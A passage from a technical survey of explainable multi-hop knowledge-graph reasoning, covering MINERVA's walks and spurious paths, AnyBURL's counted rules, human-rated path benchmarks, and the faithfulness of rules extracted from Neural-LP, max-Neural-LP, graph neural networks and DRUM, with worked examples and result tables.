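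The walk has a fixed number of steps, two or three in most of the experiments. Every entity has a link to itself, so a walk that reaches an answer early can stay there. Every link also has a reverse, so a walk can go back. In one example, MINERVA takes a wrong link and then returns over it, so some links in a path may contribute nothing to the answer.

MINERVA picks a single link at each step, whereas a memory network blends its options to keep the computation differentiable. MINERVA is therefore trained by reinforcement learning, which requires only a reward at the end of the walk, 1 if it stops at the correct entity and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm, REINFORCE, tries 20 walks for each training query and raises the probability of every link on a rewarded walk. Das and colleagues also subtract a running average of past rewards to make the updates less noisy and add a small bonus for variety.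 After training, the program keeps the 50 most probable walks and ranks the entities they reach by the walks' probabilities.

Answering through a visible path can reduce accuracy. On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, MINERVA ranked the correct answer first for 21.7% of queries. ConvE, which scores every entity with learned vectors and leaves no path, did so for 31.3%. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, MINERVA was slightly ahead, with 41.3% against 40.3%.

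### A meaningless path with full reward

Suppose the training answer for Socrates is Greece, and the graph contains these facts:

- born_in(Socrates, Athens)
- located_in(Athens, Greece)
- taught(Socrates, Plato)
- died_in(Plato, Athens)

One walk follows born_in and located_in, then stays in Greece. Another follows taught, died_in and located_in, which amounts to inferring a man's native country from where his pupil died. Both end in Greece and earn a reward of 1. The second is a spurious path because it reaches the right answer through relations that don't justify it.

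Training can even increase the spurious path's lead over the correct one. For simplicity, treat each whole walk as one option in a softmax. On average, REINFORCE then changes a walk's score in proportion to p(R − R̄), where p is the walk's probability, R its reward and R̄ the average reward. Suppose the spurious pupil path starts with a probability of 0.3, the birthplace path with 0.1, and a walk that fails with 0.6. Then R̄ is 0.4, and the scores of the first two rise by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After one such update, their probabilities are about 0.38 and 0.11, so the gap between them has grown. When all walks end in Greece, R̄ is 1 and the updates stop, whatever the split between the two paths, which is also why the mixture of Athens and Sparta was left uncorrected.

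Other queries can correct the mistake. Aristotle taught Alexander, who died in Babylon, so the pupil path leads to Iraq and earns no reward. But training will keep a spurious path that works for most queries. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example, in which a system follows a path through cities of birth and death and correctly concludes that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and most deaths are natural, so the path often gives the right answer even though the city doesn't explain the manner of death.

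### Attempts to train better paths

Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, note that spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, so training often finds them first and then explores around them. Their remedy, action dropout, randomly blocks some of the outgoing links during training. If it blocks the link from Socrates to Plato, the walk has to take born_in instead, so the birthplace path also gets some reward. Removing action dropout lowered accuracy on all five graphs they tested. On FB15k-237, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) dropped from 38.2 to 31.0 on a scale of 100. These figures measure the accuracy of the answers and don't show whether the paths were correct.

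A different problem is that a walk may reach a correct answer but get no reward because the fact is missing from the graph. Lin and colleagues' reward shaping gives such a walk partial credit, based on a separate model's estimate of how likely the missing fact is to be true.

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) rewards paths for passing through specific entities as well as for reaching the answer. This should discourage paths through concepts so general that they connect almost everything.

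In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) learn a reward for paths from questions and answers alone. They group all paths that reach the same answer and require only the group to score well, so a bad path in the group need not get credit. They also penalise each path by the share of wrong entities it returns. None of the entities the pupil path returns are wrong for Socrates, but all are wrong for Aristotle. Over many questions, such differences separate it from the birthplace path.

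To test this reward, Gao and colleagues took questions with several paths to the answer and checked which path each method ranked first. On ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions need up to four hops, the learned reward ranked the reference path first for 71.8% of the questions. Scoring each path by how well its results matched the correct answers did so for only 22.2%, so even knowing all the answers is a poor guide to the right path.

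### What the path leaves out

MINERVA's path is more plausibly part of the computation than a memory network's attention weights are, because the answer is by definition the entity at the end of the walk. If we delete the link from Athens to Greece, neither of the two walks above can reach Greece. The path therefore shows which links the program followed, and in what order.

The path does not show why the network preferred those links. That depends on the hidden state and the learned vectors, which are as hard to read here as in other networks. Das and colleagues tested how much the hidden state matters by having the network choose links using only the current entity and the query. On Kinship, a small graph of family relations, the share of queries with the correct answer ranked first fell by 27 percentage points. So two walks that reach the same entity with the same query can continue differently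 because their hidden states differ.

The choice may also have little to do with the relations in the path. In the standard design, the network receives a vector for the entity at the far end of each link. It could learn that "natural causes" is the usual manner of death and take any link that leads there. The printed path would still list the links accurately, but the network would have chosen the answer because it is common. The path also doesn't show why Greece ranked above the other candidates, since that depends on the probabilities of all the walks.

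### Rules by sampling and counting

AnyBURL avoids hidden states altogether. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe how it turns paths into rules:

1. Take a known fact, such as speaks(Ed, Dutch).
2. Walk at random from one of its entities. One walk finds that Ed lives in the Netherlands, where the language is Dutch.
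3. Write the walk as a rule about these individuals: speaks(Ed, Dutch) ← lives_in(Ed, Netherlands) ∧ language(Netherlands, Dutch).
4. Replace the names with variables: speaks(X, Y) ← lives_in(X, A) ∧ language(A, Y).
5. Count how often the rule is right. Its confidence is the number of pairs (X, Y) for which both body and head hold, divided by the number for which the body holds.

If 50 pairs match the body and the graph confirms 40 of them, the confidence is 0.8. To save time, AnyBURL estimates this from a sample. It also keeps rules that contain specific names, such as "X speaks German if X lives in Germany", because these can be more reliable than the general rule. They also work when the graph doesn't list Germany's language. The "reinforced" in the title refers to how the program divides its computing time between different kinds of path, while the rules themselves come from sampling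 and counting.

Counting can also overstate a rule's confidence when two variables stand for the same entity. For example, a rule might say that X is married to Y if X and B have the same son and B's spouse is Y. If X and B can be the same person, the rule often just restates that X's spouse is Y, and its confidence is far too high. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities. In one experiment on WN18, an older graph of word meanings, only 215 of 2,004 apparently strong rules remained under this requirement, and the share of queries with the correct answer ranked first rose from 73.9% to 93.8%.

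AnyBURL scores each candidate answer by the most confident rule that derives it. A reader can see that rule, the facts that match it and the count used to calculate its confidence. The reader can therefore also tell why one answer ranks above another, which MINERVA leaves unexplained.

The whole rule set is much harder to read than a single answer. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, note that rule learners of this kind often produce millions of rules, too many for an expert to review. When they kept only the 1% of AnyBURL's rules that made the most correct predictions on the training data, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.496 to 0.483 on WN18RR and from 0.332 to 0.295 on FB15k-237. With about 0.1% of the rules, it was still 0.418 on WN18RR, where 64 rules remained, few enough for a person to read, but only 0.200 on FB15k-237, where 5,338 remained. The accuracy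 lost in making a rule set readable therefore depends heavily on the graph.

### People rate the paths

Lv and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often paths make sense. They took 15,817 entities and 176,524 facts from Wikidata and held back 5% of the facts for testing. For each test fact, they collected every path of at most three links between its two entities, about 16 million in all. People could not rate that many, so the researchers kept only each path's sequence of relations, which left 96,019 rules.

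They then chose to annotate the 15,458 of these rules that AnyBURL had found with a confidence of at least 0.01. These covered 14.8 million of the paths. For each rule, annotators rated up to ten actual paths, 102,694 in total, as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the rule's score is the average. For example, the rule that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse scored 0. Annotators mostly accepted inferring a musician's instrument from an occupation such as guitarist. Based on samples of 500, the remaining rules got a flat score of 0.005 if AnyBURL had found them with a lower confidence and 0.069 if it had not found them.

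The benchmark has three measures:

- Path recall (PR) is the share of test facts for which a system finds at least one path to the correct entity.
- Local interpretability (LI) is the average score of the system's top-ranked path to the correct entity, over the facts for which it finds one.
- Global interpretability (GI) is PR × LI, so a fact without a path counts as 0.

Lv and colleagues tested nine systems. Where a system had several variants, the table gives the one with the highest GI. "First" is the percentage of queries for which the system ranked the correct answer first, and the other columns are also on a scale of 100.

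| System | Type | First | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | rules | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| AMIE+ | rules | 30.2 | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| RuLES | rules | 43.9 | 91.7 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| RuleGuider | walks | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| MultiHop | walks | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| DIVINE | walks | 27.0 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| MINERVA | walks | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
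| Neural-LP | rules | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| R2D2 | walks | 36.1 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 2.2 |
| Best available path | – | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The last row is the upper bound, which a system would reach by always choosing the path with the highest score. RuleGuider, the best walking system, scores 30.6, which is 51.7% below the bound of 63.4. AnyBURL is 40% below the bound, and it also beat every walking system at ranking the correct answer first. The bound is well under 100 because, for many facts, the graph contains no short path that people find fully reasonable.

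Neural-LP, which learns its rules by gradient descent, shows why the benchmark needs more than LI. Its paths scored 80.4 on average, but it found a path for only a tenth of the facts.

MultiHop, which uses action dropout and reward shaping, found paths for many more facts than MINERVA, but its LI was only 2.5 points higher. A variant with a different reward model had an LI of 27.0, lower than MINERVA's. Action dropout and reward shaping seem to have helped MultiHop reach answers much more than they helped it find reasonable paths. RuleGuider extends MultiHop by rewarding walks that match high-confidence AnyBURL rules, and its LI was 3.7 points higher than MultiHop's.

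AnyBURL's role in choosing the rules for annotation might have given it an advantage. To check, Lv and colleagues had people directly rate 300 paths from each system. They kept only paths on which at least two of three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the harder cases. AnyBURL still came first, with a GI of 35.9, ahead of RuLES at 30.9 and RuleGuider at 30.1. But MINERVA rose from 19.8 to 25.3, so the benchmark seems to have underrated it.

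### What the ratings measure

The annotators saw a picture of a path and judged whether it made sense, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is a test of plausibility, not faithfulness. AnyBURL's explanations are faithful, because the rule it reports is the one that gave the answer its score, yet its paths averaged only 38.4 for reasonableness. Conversely, MINERVA could print a reasonable path that the network chose because its destination was popular.

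Lv and colleagues have a practical answer to this objection. If people can judge whether a path is reasonable, they can decide whether to add the predicted fact to the graph. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much why the network took the path, because a path supports the answer if its links are correct and the rule behind them is sound. We can also test whether the same relations work for other entities, as with Aristotle. But checking the links one by one is not enough, because every link in a spurious path can be true. We also can't infer much from a good path for one query about how the network will choose on the next.

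Some recent evaluations rate the validity of a path separately from its relevance. In *AdaPath* (2026), nine biomedical experts rated the reasoning for ten questions separately on whether the steps were biologically valid and whether they helped answer the question. A path with true but irrelevant links would score well only on validity.

Other work compares paths with a reference instead of asking for ratings. *Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) adapts MINERVA to questions in ordinary language and measures how far its path differs from an annotated one. One measure is the number of links to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other. Another is an F1 score for the links they share. Compared with the birthplace path, the pupil path needs two edits and has an F1 of 0.4, because the two share only the link from Athens to Greece. This method avoids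 disagreements between raters, but it lowers the score of any sensible path that the annotation doesn't include.

The result also depends on how many wrong links MINERVA can follow at each step. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, studied PathQuestion, a set of questions that comes with a small graph of 3,377 facts. They tested the same questions on the larger graph from which the small one was cut, which has 375,444 facts. The average number of links leaving an entity rose from 1.5 to 5, and MINERVA's accuracy and its agreement with the reference paths both fell substantially. In the small graph, MINERVA often has only one or two links to choose from, so following the reference path there is weak evidence that the network learned to prefer it.

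The reference answers also have problems. In 33% of the records in PathQuestion-Large, a companion set, the accepted answers include the starting entity, so a walk that never leaves its starting point would get these questions right.

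## The rules extracted from Neural-LP

A path from MINERVA explains a single answer. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, designed Neural-LP so that, after training, a program can convert the network's weights into a list of rules that apply to any entity. The conversion is simple enough to do by hand. But on common benchmarks the rules derive only a small part of what the network predicts, and Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that, for some of these networks, no set of Datalog rules can be an exact match.

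### A hop as a matrix multiplication

Neural-LP's basic operation comes from Cohen (2016), in *TensorLog*, who described a logic database in which every deduction is a differentiable calculation. As in the earlier toy system with Athens and Sparta, each entity has its own coordinate and each relation has a table of 1s and 0s, its adjacency matrix. A link from entity i to entity j puts a 1 in row i and column j. If the graph contains only Socrates, Athens and Greece, in that order, the two hops from Socrates to Greece are:

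(1, 0, 0) × M_born_in = (0, 1, 0)

(0, 1, 0) × M_located_in = (0, 0, 1)

The only 1 in M_born_in is in the row for Socrates and the column for Athens, so the first multiplication moves the weight from Socrates to Athens. Together, the two multiplications apply the rule native_country(X, Y) ← born_in(X, Z) ∧ located_in(Z, Y) to Socrates. The final vector has a non-zero entry for every entity that the rule derives. Yang and colleagues write the vectors as columns and put the arguments of each fact in the opposite order, but the calculation is the same.

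Each entry also gives the number of chains of facts that lead to an entity. If a graph lists both Chios and Rhodes as Homer's birthplace, two chains lead from Homer to Greece, so the entry for Greece is 2.

In TensorLog, a person has to write the rules, and the system learns only numerical weights. Learning the rules themselves means choosing among a huge number of separate options. The graph FB15K-237 has 237 relations, which gives about 13.3 million possible rule bodies with three relations in a row. Neural-LP avoids this choice by weighting all the relations separately at each step. At step t, it gives each relation k a weight a_t^k, where the weights add up to 1, and multiplies by the blended matrix Σ_k a_t^k M_k. Three steps need only 711 weights. If we multiply out the three blends, we get one term for each of the 13.3 million bodies, so the network applies all the rules at once, each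 to a different degree. But the rules share weights, so a higher weight for born_in at the first step strengthens every rule that starts with born_in.

Useful rules differ in length, so Neural-LP also keeps all its earlier states in a memory. Each step starts from a weighted average of these states, and the answer is another weighted average:

u_0 = v

u_t = (Σ_τ b_t^τ u_τ)(Σ_k a_t^k M_k), with τ from 0 to t − 1, for each step t from 1 to T

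u_{T+1} = Σ_τ b_{T+1}^τ u_τ, with τ from 0 to T

Here v is the vector for the starting entity, T is the maximum rule length, and the b are the memory weights. An LSTM produces all the weights a and b. It takes the query relation as input but not the starting entity, so for a given relation it produces the same weights for Socrates as for anyone else. Training adjusts the LSTM to raise the score of the correct answers.

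The LSTM's hidden state of 128 numbers is as hard to read as any other hidden state. But it affects the answer only through a and b, which anyone can print. Together with the graph, a and b determine every score. Unlike MINERVA, Neural-LP cannot give more weight to one born_in link than another based on where it leads.

Because the weights belong to relations, a trained network works for entities absent from its training data. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing every training fact that shared an entity with the test facts. On FB15K-237, Neural-LP still ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 28.0% of queries, compared with 36.2% in the ordinary test. TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, did so for only 0.5%. On a set of questions about films, Neural-LP answered 94.6% correctly and a memory network 78.5%. But most of the rules it learned for these questions contain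 a single relation, so this result is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

### One extraction by hand

Take the query relation native_country, a maximum length of two, and the relations born_in, located_in and citizen_of. Suppose training has produced these weights:

- Step 1 starts from u_0 and puts 0.9 on born_in and 0.1 on citizen_of.
- Step 2 starts from 0.25 u_0 + 0.75 u_1 and puts 0.8 on located_in and 0.2 on citizen_of.
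- The answer is 0.1 u_1 + 0.9 u_2.

The extraction procedure follows every possible route through these weights:

1. Begin with an empty rule body and a confidence of 1.
2. At each step, take every partial body from the earlier steps and multiply its confidence by the memory weight of the state it comes from.
3. Add each relation in turn to the body, and multiply the confidence by that relation's weight.
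4. At the end, multiply by the memory weight that the state has in the answer.

For example, the birthplace rule takes born_in at step 1 (0.9), passes from u_1 into step 2 (0.75), takes located_in there (0.8) and enters the answer from u_2 (0.9). The product is 0.486. The complete list has eight entries:

| Body of the rule for native_country(X, Y) | Product of weights | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
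| born_in(X, Z) ∧ located_in(Z, Y) | 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.486 |
| located_in(X, Y) | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.180 |
| born_in(X, Z) ∧ citizen_of(Z, Y) | 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.122 |
| born_in(X, Y) | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.090 |
| citizen_of(X, Z) ∧ located_in(Z, Y) | 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| citizen_of(X, Y), through step 2 | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
| citizen_of(X, Z) ∧ citizen_of(Z, Y) | 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.014 |
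| citizen_of(X, Y), through step 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.010 |

Apart from rounding, the confidences add up to 1. This is always so, because the weights in each softmax add up to 1.

The procedure that Yang and colleagues published returns the whole list. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe it with an extraction threshold γ, which keeps only the entries above it. With γ = 0.1, three rules remain. Only the birthplace rule can apply to a person, because people have no located_in facts and cities have no citizenship. AnyBURL's confidences estimate how often a rule is right, whereas a Neural-LP confidence is a weight in a sum, and even a useless rule can have a fairly large one.

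The published confidences also need some care. Yang and colleagues divide each one by the largest for the same relation, so our 0.486 would appear as 1.00. One of their rules from FB15K-237 has a confidence of 1.00, although it predicts that a person married in every place that the graph lists in the person's country of nationality.

### Why the rules can be sound

Yang and colleagues used the scores only to rank candidates. A Datalog rule either derives a fact or doesn't, so Tena Cucala and colleagues add a classification threshold β and count a fact as predicted if its score is above β.

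Suppose the graph contains Socrates's birthplace, its location and his citizenship of Greece. Running the example network from Socrates then gives Greece a score of 0.541. This is the sum of 0.486 for the birthplace rule and 0.045 and 0.010 for the two citizenship entries. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the same holds for every Neural-LP network:

score of a fact = Σ (confidence × number of matches), over all entries in the list

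From this formula, we can show that the extracted rules are sound if γ is at least β:

1. Suppose an extracted rule derives a fact from some dataset. Then its body matches the dataset at least once.
2. The procedure kept the rule, so the rule's confidence is above γ.
3. The rule therefore adds more than γ to the network's score for the fact.
4. None of the weights is negative, so no other term can lower the score. It stays above γ, and γ is at least β.
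5. The network therefore predicts the fact too.

This guarantee can fail when γ is below β. If β is 0.5 and a rule has a confidence of 0.5, a single match scores 0.5, which is not above β, so the network does not predict the fact. But a procedure with a γ of 0.4 would keep the rule, which would then derive the fact.

The proof does not cover the variant of the network that rescales the memory vectors to unit length, which Yang and colleagues found sometimes helped training. In this variant, a new fact that sends weight to a second entity reduces the first entity's share. Extra facts can therefore lower a score, so the fourth step of the proof fails.

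### Predictions that no extracted rule covers

Even a sound rule set can miss many predictions, because the procedure judges each entry in isolation and the network adds them up. Suppose β and γ are both 0.5. The network predicts Greece for Socrates with a score of 0.541, but the procedure extracts nothing, since the largest confidence is 0.486. The network needs both the birthplace and the citizenship to make this prediction. A Datalog rule can express that:

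native_country(X, Y) ← born_in(X, Z) ∧ located_in(Z, Y) ∧ citizen_of(X, Y)

The procedure never produces this rule, however, because it only builds chains that lead from X to Y.

The procedure can also discard a rule that it has built. The citizenship rule appears twice in the table because the network can apply it at either step. Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 and the graph contains only Socrates's citizenship. The score for Greece is 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.055, so the network predicts Greece, but both entries for the rule fall below γ. The procedure could fix this by adding up the confidences of identical rules and comparing the total with γ.

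No change to the procedure can help when the network relies on several matches of the same rule, at least as long as the output has to be ordinary Datalog. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved this with a very small network. Their example uses letters for the relations and entities, but it could just as well describe a social network that suggests accounts to follow. Its only rule has a confidence of 0.5:

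suggest(X, Z) ← follows(X, Y) ∧ follows(Y, Z)

The classification threshold β is 0.75. In the smaller of two datasets, Ann follows Ben and Ben follows Dan. The larger one also contains the facts that Ann follows Carl and that Carl follows Dan. At step 1 the network gives follows a weight of 0.5, and at step 2 a weight of 1. (The rest of the weight at step 1 can go to a relation that neither dataset contains.) Starting from Ann, we get:

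| Dataset | State after step 1 | State after step 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | Ben 0.5 | Dan 0.5 | none |
| Two paths | Ben 0.5, Carl 0.5 | Dan 1.0 | suggest(Ann, Dan) |

The network suggests Dan to Ann only if at least two of the accounts she follows also follow him. This is a sensible policy, but no Datalog program can copy it. To see why, suppose that some program is faithful to the network, and merge Carl into Ben:

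1. The network predicts suggest(Ann, Dan) from the larger dataset, so the program must derive it there.
2. Some rule in the program therefore has a body that matches facts in the larger dataset. In this match, replace Carl with Ben wherever he occurs.
3. The replacement turns follows(Ann, Carl) into follows(Ann, Ben) and follows(Carl, Dan) into follows(Ben, Dan). Both of these facts are in the smaller dataset, and so are all the facts that don't mention Carl.
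4. The body of the rule therefore matches the smaller dataset too, and the program derives suggest(Ann, Dan) there.
5. The network does not predict this fact from the smaller dataset, so the program is unsound, which contradicts the assumption.

The replacement would fail for a rule that mentioned Carl by name, but a program is finite, so we can always give the fourth account a name that the program doesn't contain. Applying the rules repeatedly doesn't help either, because the same replacement works for every derived fact.

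The proof relies on the fact that two variables in a Datalog rule can stand for the same entity. A rule that requires two accounts, Y and W, between Ann and Dan would still match if both were Ben. AnyBURL's requirement that different variables stand for different entities would prevent this. An explicit condition Y ≠ W would also prevent it, and the multipath rules for DRUM, a successor to Neural-LP, use such conditions for this purpose.

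Yang and colleagues do not seem to have intended this counting. They define an entity's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it, which would give Dan 0.5 in both datasets. But their matrix product adds a rule's confidence again for every match. Cohen had already described TensorLog's calculation as a version of weighted model counting, a standard problem in logic where you add up the weights of all the ways to make a formula true.

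The network also never fully discards a rule, because it counts matches and a softmax weight is never exactly zero. If β is 0.01, a rule with a confidence of 0.0001 leads to a prediction once it has 101 matches.

### How much the rules miss in practice

Tena Cucala and colleagues measured the gap on 12 benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, a graph of facts collected from the web. They trained networks with a maximum rule length of three and extracted rules with γ equal to β. They ran the network and the rules on the same incomplete test graph and counted the facts each produced. Since these rules are sound, dividing the rules' count by the network's gives the share of the network's predictions that the rules account for.

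The rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts on the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 sets, and typically 5% to 30% on the WN18RR sets. Across nine thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5, the highest share on any benchmark was 54%, at the lowest threshold. On the four FB15K-237 sets, the share fell from between 1.0% and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001 to between 0.1% and 0.2% at 0.01. At 0.5, the rules derived none of the predicted facts on any of the 12 benchmarks.

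The confidence of a three-hop rule is the product of seven weights. Each of the three steps has one weight for the relation and one for the memory, and the answer has one more. The first memory weight is always 1, because there is only one earlier state to choose from. The other six are usually below 0.5, and 0.5⁶ is only about 0.016, so a threshold of 0.01 removes most long rules. The network's own score doesn't shrink in the same way because it adds up many of these small products. For example, ten matches at 0.008 each give 0.08.

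The threshold γ also limits how many rules can pass. The confidences for a relation add up to 1, so fewer than 1/γ of them can be above γ. At most 99 rules per relation can pass a threshold of 0.01, and at most one can pass 0.5. The FB15K-237 sets have 180 to 219 relations, so the total confidence is shared among millions of possible three-hop rules. The WN18RR sets have 9 to 11 relations and at most 1,331 such rules. This is probably a large part of why extraction worked better on WN18RR.

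A lower γ would recover more of the predictions, but if it is below β, the rules may no longer be sound.

The gap may also help explain why people in the study by Lv and colleagues rated Neural-LP's few paths so highly. The few strongest rules may well make sense to people even if most predictions come from sums of weak ones.

Published accuracy figures do not reveal the gap, because they usually describe the network and not the rules that a person would read. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, point this out for the differentiable rule learners in their comparison and report both figures for their own system, which can also learn rules with branches and loops. On three small graphs, they measured how often each version ranked the correct answer first:

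| Graph | Network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family (family relations) | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Kinships (kinship terms in an Aboriginal Australian community) | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 87.8% | 71.2% |

One extracted rule shows how accuracy gets lost. It defines who is a niece of whom, and the network had split its weight between "aunt" and "uncle". The extraction procedure turned this split into the condition that the older relative is an aunt or an uncle. But another condition in the same rule requires this relative to be somebody's brother, so the rule never applies to an aunt.

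### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues solved the problem with max-Neural-LP, a version of the network that takes the largest term wherever Neural-LP adds terms. In the ordinary matrix product, the new value for entity j is Σ_i v_i M_ij, while in max-Neural-LP it is the largest of the products v_i M_ij. The sums over relations and over earlier states also become maxima, because otherwise different rules could still combine to push a fact over the threshold.

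For Socrates, the score for Greece becomes 0.486, the largest of its three terms, instead of 0.541. In the social network, Dan gets 0.5 from both datasets, and the network suggests him in neither.

With γ equal to β, the extracted rules are now faithful. They are sound for nearly the same reason as before, since a matching rule raises the maximum to at least its own confidence. To prove completeness, suppose the network predicts a fact. The fact's score is above β and, because it is a maximum, equals the term for a single rule. That term is the rule's confidence if the body matches and 0 if it doesn't. Since β is not negative, the score is positive, so the body matches and the rule's confidence equals the score. The confidence is therefore above β, which means the procedure kept the rule, and the rule derives the fact.

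Besides showing that the outputs match, this proof lets readers identify the rule (or rules, if there is a tie) that set the score of a particular prediction, as they can with AnyBURL. Nothing in Neural-LP, including the rule itself, explains why the LSTM gave the rule that confidence.

To compare the accuracy of the two networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues asked them to tell missing facts from an equal number of false ones, which they sampled from pairs of entities at most three links apart. For each network and benchmark, they chose the β that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data. The F1 scores on the test data, in percent, were:

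| Benchmarks | Network | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | Neural-LP | 23.1 | 38.9 | 37.1 | 44.3 |
| FB15K-237 | max-Neural-LP | 23.5 | 43.9 | 38.1 | 44.8 |
| NELL-995 | Neural-LP | 46.9 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 12.3 |
| NELL-995 | max-Neural-LP | 48.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
| WN18RR | Neural-LP | 16.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| WN18RR | max-Neural-LP | 16.1 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 13.3 |

The max-Neural-LP F1 scores for NELL-995 v1 and v3 are recalculated from the published precision and recall, because the printed F1 scores do not match those figures.

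Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural-LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, often by a small margin. Its largest gain was on v4 of NELL-995, mainly because it found 53.4% of the missing facts, while Neural-LP found 6.8%. Both took about the same time to train.

Both networks did badly on WN18RR. On v3, max-Neural-LP classified only 17.0% of the facts correctly, compared with 46.0% for Neural-LP, because it accepted many false ones. Always answering "false" would have scored 50%. The F1 scores obscure this gap in accuracy between the networks. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was also slightly lower for max-Neural-LP on all four WN18RR sets, though it was higher on all four FB15K-237 sets. So requiring faithful rules reduced accuracy only slightly compared with Neural-LP, but Neural-LP itself did poorly on these tests. Both networks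 were limited partly because many missing facts link entities more than three steps apart, which neither can reach.

Faithful rule sets can also be very long. The best threshold β for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, which almost 100,000 entries per relation could pass. As with AnyBURL, a single prediction is much easier to check than the whole rule set.

### The same restrictions in graph neural networks

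Graph neural networks give each entity a vector and update it repeatedly using its neighbours' vectors. They usually add up the neighbours' vectors, so they can count too. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) studies such networks when no weight between the layers is negative. If the network takes only the maximum of the neighbours' values, an ordinary Datalog program can match it exactly. If it adds the values, a Datalog program can still match it, as long as the rules may contain inequalities. A finite program is enough even though an entity can have any number of neighbours.

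*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends this approach to networks that predict a link using a score computed from the vectors of two entities. It also gives a practical test of whether a rule is sound. For the birthplace rule, we would build a tiny dataset with one person, one city and one country, linked as in the rule's body, and run the network on it. If the network predicts the rule's head there, it will also predict it in any larger dataset with the same pattern, because extra facts can never lower a score. We would have to repeat the test for every way two variables could stand for the same entity.

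This test only works if adding facts never removes any of the network's predictions, which the relational graph networks without sound rules did not guarantee. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* concluded that performance trades off against rule extraction. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, accuracy either dropped slightly or rose when they restricted the networks so that added facts could not remove predictions. But this restriction excludes some popular ways of scoring links. TransE, for example, scores a link by the distance between two points, and increasing a coordinate can move the points closer together or further apart.

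## Exact rules for DRUM and what they cost

Neural-LP's rules cover too few of the network's predictions, and some of the highest-ranked rules are wrong. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) traced the wrong rules to the way rules share weights, and introduced a successor that can keep good rules separate. But DRUM, like Neural-LP, counts matches, so ordinary Datalog cannot always reproduce its predictions. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) offers two ways to get exact rules. One uses a richer rule language, but its rule sets can become extremely large. The other simplifies the network, which makes it much less accurate on some graphs.

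### Why wrong rules rank high

Suppose a network has to learn who is whose uncle, and two rules are correct:

uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ mother(Z, Y)

uncle(X, Y) ← husband(X, Z) ∧ aunt(Z, Y)

Neural-LP has a single set of relation weights for each step. Say it puts 0.6 on brother and 0.4 on husband at the first step, and 0.6 on mother and 0.4 on aunt at the second. Its memory weights multiply all two-step rules by the same number, so we can leave them out. The confidences are then:

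| | mother(Z, Y) | aunt(Z, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| brother(X, Z) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| husband(X, Z) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The second correct rule ranks last, below both mixed rules. One of the mixed rules implies that the husband of Y's mother, who is usually Y's father, is Y's uncle.

Different weights would not solve the problem. The table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, so its two diagonals always have the same product, here 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.24 × 0.24. The mixed rules therefore cannot both be weaker than the weaker correct rule.

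Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version for rules of the maximum length. If we replace the conditions of any such rule one at a time with the relation that has the largest weight at that step, the confidence never falls, and we end at the top-ranked rule. Doing this from two different rules gives a chain that connects them through the top rule. Neighbours in the chain differ in one condition, and no rule in it has lower confidence than both starting rules. So if a network learns two correct three-condition rules that differ in all three conditions, it also learns at least two others with substantial confidence. It also follows that, barring ties, the second-best rule differs from the best in only one condition, whether or not that rule makes sense.

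Neural-LP's three top rules for "son" on the Family graph fit this pattern:

1. son(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ son(Z, Y)
2. son(X, Y) ← brother(X, Y)
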